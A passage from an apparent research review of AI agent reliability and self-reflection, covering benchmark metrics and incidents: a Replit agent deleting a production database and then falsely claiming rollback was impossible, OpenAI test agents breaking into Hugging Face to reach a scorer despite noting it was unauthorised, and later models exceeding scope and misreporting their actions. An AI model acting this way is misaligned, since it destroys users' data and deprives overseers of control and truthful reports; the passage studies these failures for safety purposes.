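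The dashboard pages for single agents give exact values for the 26 airline tasks. The table draws on Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The rows marked "derived" follow from the others by arithmetic:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
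| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks with mixed results (derived) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks completed in every run (derived) | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Runs without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

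These figures fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper. For GPT-5.5, 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 runs, and no number of successes out of 130 rounds to it. The other two accuracies also fit 78 runs but not 130. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores one ninth for consistency and every other task scores 1, so the number of mixed tasks can be calculated from the consistency score.

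On this reading, each model's outcome consistency differs from the next by only one task out of 26, which could easily be luck. The models differ far more in whether they consistently succeed or fail. Claude 3 Haiku failed at least 16 of the tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 completed at least 18 every time. GPT-5.5's score for succeeding in all three runs was about 70%, some nine points below its average accuracy.

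GPT-5.5 was much less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model gives it a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, where its accuracy was 62.8%, and 0.84 on τ-bench. Its overall reliability was 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's open-ended tasks give agents more ways to go wrong. A customer-service agent chooses from a short list of tools, while an agent searching the web can take a different route each time.

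### Knowing which answers are wrong

Discrimination is the most informative of the twelve metrics for self-reflection because it measures whether an agent's judgments of its own work distinguish successes from failures.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination improved less. On GAIA, discrimination showed no noticeable improvement over the two years and got worse in some of the newest models, though most models could still raise their accuracy a little by withholding their least confident answers. On τ-bench, discrimination generally improved but started very low. For most models, withholding the least confident results worked no better than withholding results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to identify failures.

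Greater capability didn't reliably help. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80.0%, has an average discrimination of 0.54, which is barely better than guessing and tied for the lowest among the 15 agents. Its Brier score is a respectable 0.81, presumably because it is confident and usually right.

RefGRPO's 7-billion-parameter agent had a similar weakness. A large commercial model can look well calibrated just because it is right so often that its confidence is usually justified.

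### Smaller models, reasoning models and broken tools

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. This is plausible for the path an agent takes, since two of the less accurate agents in the tracker, at 27.6% and 44.2%, have some of the highest scores for choosing the same types of action each time. But weak models' outcomes are consistent partly because they fail the same tasks every time, so a higher score does not necessarily make a model preferable. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, has an average outcome consistency of 0.80, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.5.

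Across all models, agents mostly chose similar actions from run to run but took them in different orders.

Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the other models. They are the closest in the study to agents that reflect, since they tend to check and revise their reasoning as they write. But they were not significantly better in predictability on GAIA or in consistency on τ-bench, and their reliability improved less than their accuracy. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning models include several of the newest and most capable models.

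Almost every model scored close to 1 for handling tool faults, which is hard to reconcile with the large losses in AgentNoiseBench. The difference may come from how the Princeton test injects faults. In the pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees anything, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return a lasting fault. An attempt with ten calls would include at least one about 19% of the time, compared with 89% in Agent-Reflex's training. Most of the faults are also explicit errors such as timeouts. Only 5% are truncated data, which an agent could mistake for a complete result. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would recover from badly broken tools.

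Rephrasing caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where several models did much worse when the same question was worded differently. The study varies one condition at a time, whereas *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes measuring the conditions together, as a surface that shows how success changes with the number of repeated runs, the amount of rephrasing and the rate of faults. This could reveal an agent that can handle a timeout or an oddly worded instruction, but not both at once.

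### What reflection could improve or make worse

Reflection should raise consistency on tasks that an agent usually completes. Suppose it repairs half of an agent's failed runs and spoils 0.5% of its successful ones. These invented figures show the effect on an easy task and a hard one:

| | Success per run | Outcome consistency | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, no reflection | 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
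| Easy task, reflection | 95% | 0.79 | 64% |
| Hard task, no reflection | 10% | 0.64 | almost never |
| Hard task, reflection | 55% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

On the hard task, reflection makes the agent over five times as likely to succeed but sharply lowers its consistency score. Anyone who measured only consistency could conclude that the training had done harm. That would be partly right for someone who has to rely on the agent unattended, because people can plan around an agent that always fails at a task but are tempted to use one that succeeds half the time.

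Paths and resource use would probably become less consistent too, because an agent that reflects only when it suspects a mistake will take more steps in some runs than in others. If five runs at a task take 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20 tool calls, the study's formula for consistency of resource use gives about 0.70, compared with 1 if every run takes 10. The GAIA results show some sign of this. Claude and Gemini models took many more actions on harder questions, and most models' resource use became less predictable as the questions got harder. Reflecting at fixed points would keep resource use steadier, but the agent would also review work that was fine, and sometimes spoil it.

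Reflection is most likely to improve robustness when a tool returns something wrong or incomplete, because an agent that checks the result can try another source. But the tests with AgentNoiseBench showed that noise can also mislead an agent that thinks about it at length. Too few faults reached the agents in Princeton's tests to show which effect is larger.

Reflection has the most to offer for predictability, because the agent already has to look back over its work when asked how confident it is. Training on accurate verdicts could improve its confidence estimates. But the mistakes that remain after reflection will tend to be the ones the agent can't detect, as probably happened in RefGRPO's multi-turn tests. Its confidence may then separate successes from failures less well than before, even though it makes fewer errors.

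The effect on safety depends on when the agent reflects. Rereading the policy before issuing a refund can prevent a violation, but an agent that rereads it afterwards may only be able to report one. A hasty correction can also cause new harm, such as refunding the customer twice. Incorrect charges and refunds were already the most common violation on τ-bench.

Kirgis (2025), one of the researchers on the Princeton study, reported from an earlier analysis of agent logs that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution. Checking probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because tasks with answers that are easy to verify may also be easier in general.

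A direct test would run the same agent many times with reflection allowed and many times with it suppressed, then compare the results on all four dimensions. This would be particularly useful for small trained agents, because the main results for STeP, ROFT, RefGRPO and Agent-Reflex are average scores. A gain of five points could mean that an agent has learned to do a few more tasks reliably or that it has become slightly more likely to succeed on all of them.

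### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

One objection to this approach is that reliability will improve without separate work as models get better. A model that never fails is perfectly consistent, and reporting full confidence would be accurate every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it, and that researchers keep moving to harder tasks as old ones become easy. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. For example, the tracker lists two agents with accuracies of 79.0% and 80.0%. The first scores 0.78 for taking its actions in the same order each time and 0.66 for discrimination, compared with 0.63 and 0.54 for the second. But the second commits fewer violations, and much less severe ones. Someone who had to audit every step might prefer the first, while someone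 worried about serious mistakes might prefer the second.

The objection is stronger than this answer suggests, though, because the metrics depend on accuracy more than the researchers intended. By the formula, an agent that averages 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64 for outcome consistency, while one that averages 50% can score 0. The four agents in the tracker with accuracy above 74% all score between 0.81 and 0.87, and among the rest only Claude 3 Haiku reaches 0.80. Accuracy also raises the Brier score, as shown above. Discrimination and the order of actions are better evidence for treating reliability as separate from accuracy, since neither improves automatically as an agent gets more tasks right.

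In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think high-stakes autonomous work requires between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to get there. They also acknowledge that reliability, though improving more slowly than accuracy, may not be improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through their data at the time would have reached perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. That is a reasonable guess, but the study has no agents in that range to test it on.

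### Reliability and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reads each suggestion from a coding assistant will catch many of the bad ones, which is how such tools became popular despite making plenty of mistakes. A customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has nobody to catch its mistakes. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use.

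To replace a human reviewer, an agent that reflects on its work would have to stop or ask for help in the particular cases where it is about to fail. Discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75 suggest that even large models often can't identify those cases. An agent could pass a test of average calibration and still have this problem.

Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind several known incidents, including one in which an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database. This is plausible but not demonstrated, because they matched the incidents to metrics afterwards and did not test the products involved.

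## Agents that exceeded their permissions, and models trained to report it

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs called SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent, which writes and changes software in response to plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when nothing on the live system was supposed to change. SFist (2025) described screenshots Lemkin posted in which the agent admitted ignoring instructions to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" them.

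Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called the deletion unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and, NDTV reports, promised a postmortem to establish what had happened.

### What the agent wrote afterwards

Lemkin questioned the agent about the deletion, and its answers were a mixture of true, false and uncheckable statements:

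| The agent's statement | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the production data | True: Masad confirmed it |
| It had broken explicit instructions | Fits Lemkin's account of the freeze |
| A rollback was impossible and every version of the database was gone | False: Lemkin got the data back |
| It had destroyed months of work | Doubtful: the experiment lasted 12 days, and the data was recoverable |
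| It had "panicked instead of thinking" | None either way |

The false statement about the rollback could have done the most harm, because a user who believed it might have given up on the data. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked even though the agent had told him recovery was impossible. He thought the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The posts don't show which, and a language model can produce a confident false statement without aiming to deceive. Lemkin later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged what the agent told him.

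The agent's statement that it "panicked", which many headlines repeated, is weak evidence about why it ran the command. A model asked why it did something generates a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which by then includes the deletion and an angry user's messages. The model in Huang and colleagues' yogurt example did something similar when it invented a problem on request. The agent also said that some queries had come back empty, and a log would show whether they had, but it couldn't show whether the agent panicked.

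Lemkin also had the agent rate the severity of what it had done, and it gave itself 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. This shows that the agent could condemn the deletion after a user objected, but not that it would have condemned the command before running it, when doing so might have prevented the deletion.

### Reflection before the command

In most of the reflection described so far, the agent reviews a step it has already taken. That works when it can correct a mistake, such as by clicking "beige" after "green", but it can't undo a deletion without a backup. It therefore needs to reflect after writing the delete command and before running it.

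In Lemkin's case, it would have been enough for the agent to compare its next command with two written rules, one against making changes and one about showing them first. Stav and colleagues found that review helps most where a model can easily check its work, and this comparison looks like such a case. The published accounts quote what the agent wrote afterwards, so they don't show whether it skipped the comparison or made it and went ahead anyway.

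Without an explicit rule, the agent has to judge whether to stop and ask. If *p* is the probability that an action is harmful or unauthorised, *L* the loss if it is, and *k* the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{k}{L}$$

Suppose asking takes ten minutes of somebody's time and rebuilding a lost database takes 100 hours. The agent should ask whenever it sees more than a 1 in 600 chance that the deletion is a mistake. With a working backup that takes 20 minutes to restore, the threshold rises to 1 in 2. (This counts only time. An owner may want the agent to ask in any case.)

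The 50% threshold that RefGRPO's reward implies is reasonable for a query but far too lax for a deletion. Probably no current agent can tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100 risk, given how poorly confidence ratings separated successes from failures in the Princeton tests. A fixed rule to ask before every deletion removes the need to estimate the risk. The agent also needs to know whether it can undo an action, and Replit's agent was wrong about this, at least after the deletion.

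Replit's response relied little on the agent's judgment. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. An agent without access to the production database can't delete it, however badly it reasons.

### Recognising a limit and crossing it

In July 2026, a year after the Replit incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This incident was much larger, and there is a record of what the agents wrote before and during the unauthorised act, which the Replit accounts lack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which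 evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Each agent in the test had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw, and the instructions prohibited other approaches. Roughly 30% to 40% of the targets could not be broken into through the specified flaw, which the test's developers had not intended. Agents given these targets began looking for other ways to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

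The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping the other agents. The categories overlap, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

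The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had not used such a check. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but hundreds of them spent days reasoning about this nonexistent obstacle. More reasoning did not correct the mistake, because they kept building on the same false assumption.

The agents often reasoned accurately about what they were permitted to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Another agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

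Reflection sometimes changed what an agent did. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers because of the ethical risk, but went on using credentials it had no right to. A third suggested to the other agents that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access, and they never sent the email. The agents could apparently consider the ethics of a single action without applying the same reasoning to the break-in as a whole.

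That agent asked other agents for consent, not a human. The researchers found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. Several treated the other agents as the proper authority. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate with each other in certain cases, which might explain this, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

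### How far this counts against reflection

These transcripts show that an agent can think about its limits and still exceed them. They don't show that thinking made the agents more likely to break the rules.

One reason is that nearly all the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message channel, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched. An agent that decided its task was impossible and stopped would probably not appear in them. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the channel during the main period joined the attack, but these agents had already left their assigned task, so this is not the rate among all agents that reflected.

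There was also no comparison group of agents that reasoned less. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and persistence may explain more of the behaviour than reflection. An agent may also write reasons for a decision the model would have made anyway. Removing the reasoning would then leave the behaviour the same but make it harder to see.

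The analysis has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Their finding that agents recognised the act as unintended comes from classifiers run over only 10 to 30 transcripts. Still, the quotations are explicit enough that the basic point doesn't depend on the exact rate.

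The earlier formula for self-correction needs one change to fit cases like this. Once an agent has recognised a mistake in its work, what matters is whether it can repair it. Once it has recognised that an action is forbidden, what matters is whether it stops. If it recognises a share *d* of forbidden actions in advance and stops at a share *s* of those, then

$$\text{share prevented} = d \times s$$

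Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent recognises half of all forbidden actions and stops at 90% of those, so it prevents 45% of the total. If training raises recognition to 90% but the agent now finds reasons to continue in 60% of those cases, it prevents only 36%, because it stops less often when it recognises a forbidden action. The Hugging Face attackers apparently had a high rate of recognition but very rarely stopped.

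Later models have also exceeded their permissions in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model carried out unrequested attacks on software that others depend on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it seemed harmless or because nothing explicitly forbade it. In some tests, the second reason did not hold, because the instructions ruled out everything not listed as in scope.

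OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in these tests, nothing real was attacked, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. If it thought the target was imaginary, "harmless" was a correct judgment. But the agent would then be deciding for itself when its instructions apply, and a wrong decision could do real damage.

### A model that neither asked nor reported accurately

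OpenAI later withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from 28 September 2026, the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, at times giving inaccurate accounts of what it had or had not done.

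Replit's agent had failed at the same two points. It acted without asking, and part of its account afterwards was false. When an agent does both, the user loses the chance to stop the action and may not find out what needs repairing.

In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company faces a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when it meets obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

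This trade-off matters when training an agent to recover from failure. The same "access denied" error can come from an expired login, which the agent should renew, or from a permission limit, which it should respect. An agent that has learned only to overcome obstacles will treat both the same way.

The later release of GPT-6.2 is not in itself evidence that the company has found the right balance.

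### Where a second look made answers safer

Some experimental evidence supports using reflection as a safeguard. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.2-3B in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*. All three models are now old, and the task involved no tools.

The researchers collected 445 offensive French sentences that all three models had translated into English when they should have refused, and 482 harmless ones that they had rightly translated. Each model then reviewed the sentence and its translation and decided whether to withhold it. GPT-4o-mini blocked 75.8% of the offensive translations and kept 97.8% of the harmless ones. Gemini blocked only 36.3% of the offensive translations but did not become less helpful.

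Llama-3.2-3B, the only small model tested, did not become significantly safer and refused more harmless requests. Its overall accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 86.8% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures match the average of the two rates, so a model that let every translation through would have scored 50%. One old 3-billion-parameter model can't represent all small models, but its result gives no reason to assume that a safeguard that works on a larger model will also work on a smaller one.

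As a control, Liu and colleagues also had the models judge the French sentence alone, with a prompt to watch for unsafe content. GPT caught just as many offensive sentences this way as with reflection, but kept only 82.9% of the harmless ones. So reflection reduced false alarms, probably because the model could see the translation as well as the original.

That can make a large difference when violations are rare. Take 10,000 requests, 100 of them offensive, and suppose the rates stay the same:

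| Check | Offensive requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the request alone | 76 | about 1,690 |
| Reviewing the request and the answer | 76 | about 220 |

Even with reflection, about three quarters of the blocked requests would be harmless, but people will tolerate 220 needless refusals more readily than 1,690. Asking for confirmation too often creates the same problem, since users may start approving everything without reading it.

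GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 63.1% to 86.8% depending on how the researchers worded the request to reflect. In the same study's maths tests, the prompts that led models to change more wrong answers also led them to change more right ones.

The review in this experiment came after the model had written its translation but before a user would have seen it. An agent could likewise draft a command, review it together with its instructions, and only then run it. The analogy is imperfect because a reviewer can read the whole translation, while the effects of a command depend on a system that the agent may only partly understand.

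### Rewarding a confession separately from the answer

An agent that has broken a rule can still report it. In December 2025, OpenAI published *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which describes training a model to write a separate report after its answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, including implied ones, states whether it followed each, and notes anything it was unsure about. OpenAI calls this report a confession, even when it states that the model followed every instruction.

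The training gives the answer and the confession separate rewards. The confession earns its reward only for honesty, and nothing in it raises or lowers the reward for the answer. Suppose the model has to make a program pass its tests without editing the tests, and the grader for the answer checks only whether they pass:

| Attempt | Reward for the answer | Reward for the confession |
|---|---|---|
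| Fixes the program, reports this | 1 | 1 |
| Edits the tests, confesses | 1 | 1 |
| Edits the tests, denies it | 1 | 0 |
| Fails without breaking a rule, reports this | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, confessing earns the model more reward and doesn't reduce its reward for the answer. If it did, training would favor denial whenever the model could fool the judge. RefGRPO is closer to that arrangement because it combines the two rewards, and it still discourages honest admissions of failure in mixed groups.

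The drawback of this separation is that the model gets full marks for editing the tests, as in the second row. Training on confessions therefore makes violations easier to see but does not by itself make them rarer. Developers could penalise the violations that confessions reveal, but that risks bringing back the incentive to hide them.

The method also assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy the judge. This is plausible for a flagrant violation, where a convincing cover story takes more work than an admission, but less clear when the violation is subtle and the judge would probably miss it.

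OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. The share of violations that went unconfessed was higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all runs, including those without a violation. If the model had broken an instruction in a fifth of the runs, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

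A model can only confess to what it recognises. If RefGRPO's agent didn't notice that its query used the wrong date, asking it for a full and honest report would not have revealed the error. A model should find it easier to report breaking an explicit rule, since both the rule and the action are in its context.

The Hugging Face agents might have written quite accurate confessions, given how openly they discussed permission in their reasoning. Some of them gave the lack of a reporting channel as a reason for not telling anyone, and a required report would have removed that excuse. But a report made only at the end of a run comes too late for an agent that works for several days. A report before each risky action would be more useful, and closer to a request for permission than a confession.

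GPT-6.1 Astra gave inaccurate accounts of its actions nine months after OpenAI published this research. It is unclear whether OpenAI had trained that model to confess, so the failure isn't a test of the method, but it does show that OpenAI still had not solved the problem of getting its models to report their actions honestly.

### What this implies for small agents

None of these cases involves a small open model trained to reflect. A small agent can still do damage even if it couldn't organise an attack like the one on Hugging Face. With the right credentials, an 8-billion-parameter agent can delete a database with one command.

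Outcome rewards create a particular problem when an agent can't complete a task within its permissions. Suppose four attempts at a booking all meet a limit on what the agent may spend. Three stop and tell the customer. The fourth uses a payment card that another customer has left on file, and the booking goes through. If the reward depends only on the booking, GRPO gives these advantages:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
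|---|---|---|
| Stops and tells the customer (three attempts) | 0 | −0.58 |
| Uses another customer's card (one attempt) | 1 | +1.73 |

Training would strongly reinforce the one attempt the agent should not have made. If that attempt had included a reflection such as "this card is not the customer's, but the task requires a booking", training would reinforce that too. ReGRPO, which rewards reflections that lead to success, could make this worse unless its definition of success includes staying within the rules.

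The obvious remedy is to add training tasks where stopping is the right outcome, and reward the agent for stopping. That would reverse the signs in the table. OpenAI appears to be moving in this direction by changing its training so that agents learn to stop when a task is broken, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. This brings back Jain's trade-off, because an agent rewarded for stopping may start to stop at obstacles it could legitimately overcome. Training therefore needs both tasks where the agent should stop and tasks where it should continue, and they should look similar enough that the agent has to read its permissions to tell them apart.

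The small-agent methods described earlier offer little practice of this kind. STeP and Re-ReST trained only on successful attempts. Agent-Reflex came closer, with rules that cover when to ask the user or give up, but it kept only tasks that an agent could still complete, so its agent almost always had a way past the tool failures it met. The customer-service benchmarks include written policies, so a higher score partly reflects better rule-following, but an average score doesn't show how an agent behaves when the rules and the goal conflict.

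To test how learning to reflect affects a small agent's respect for its permissions, researchers could give it two versions of the same task, one that it can finish within its permissions and one that it can't, both before and after the training. They would record how often it recognises the limit in writing, how often it then stops, and how often it reports a violation accurately when asked. If the trained agent scored higher on the feasible version but stopped less often on the other, it would have learned to recover from failure at the expense of respecting its limits.
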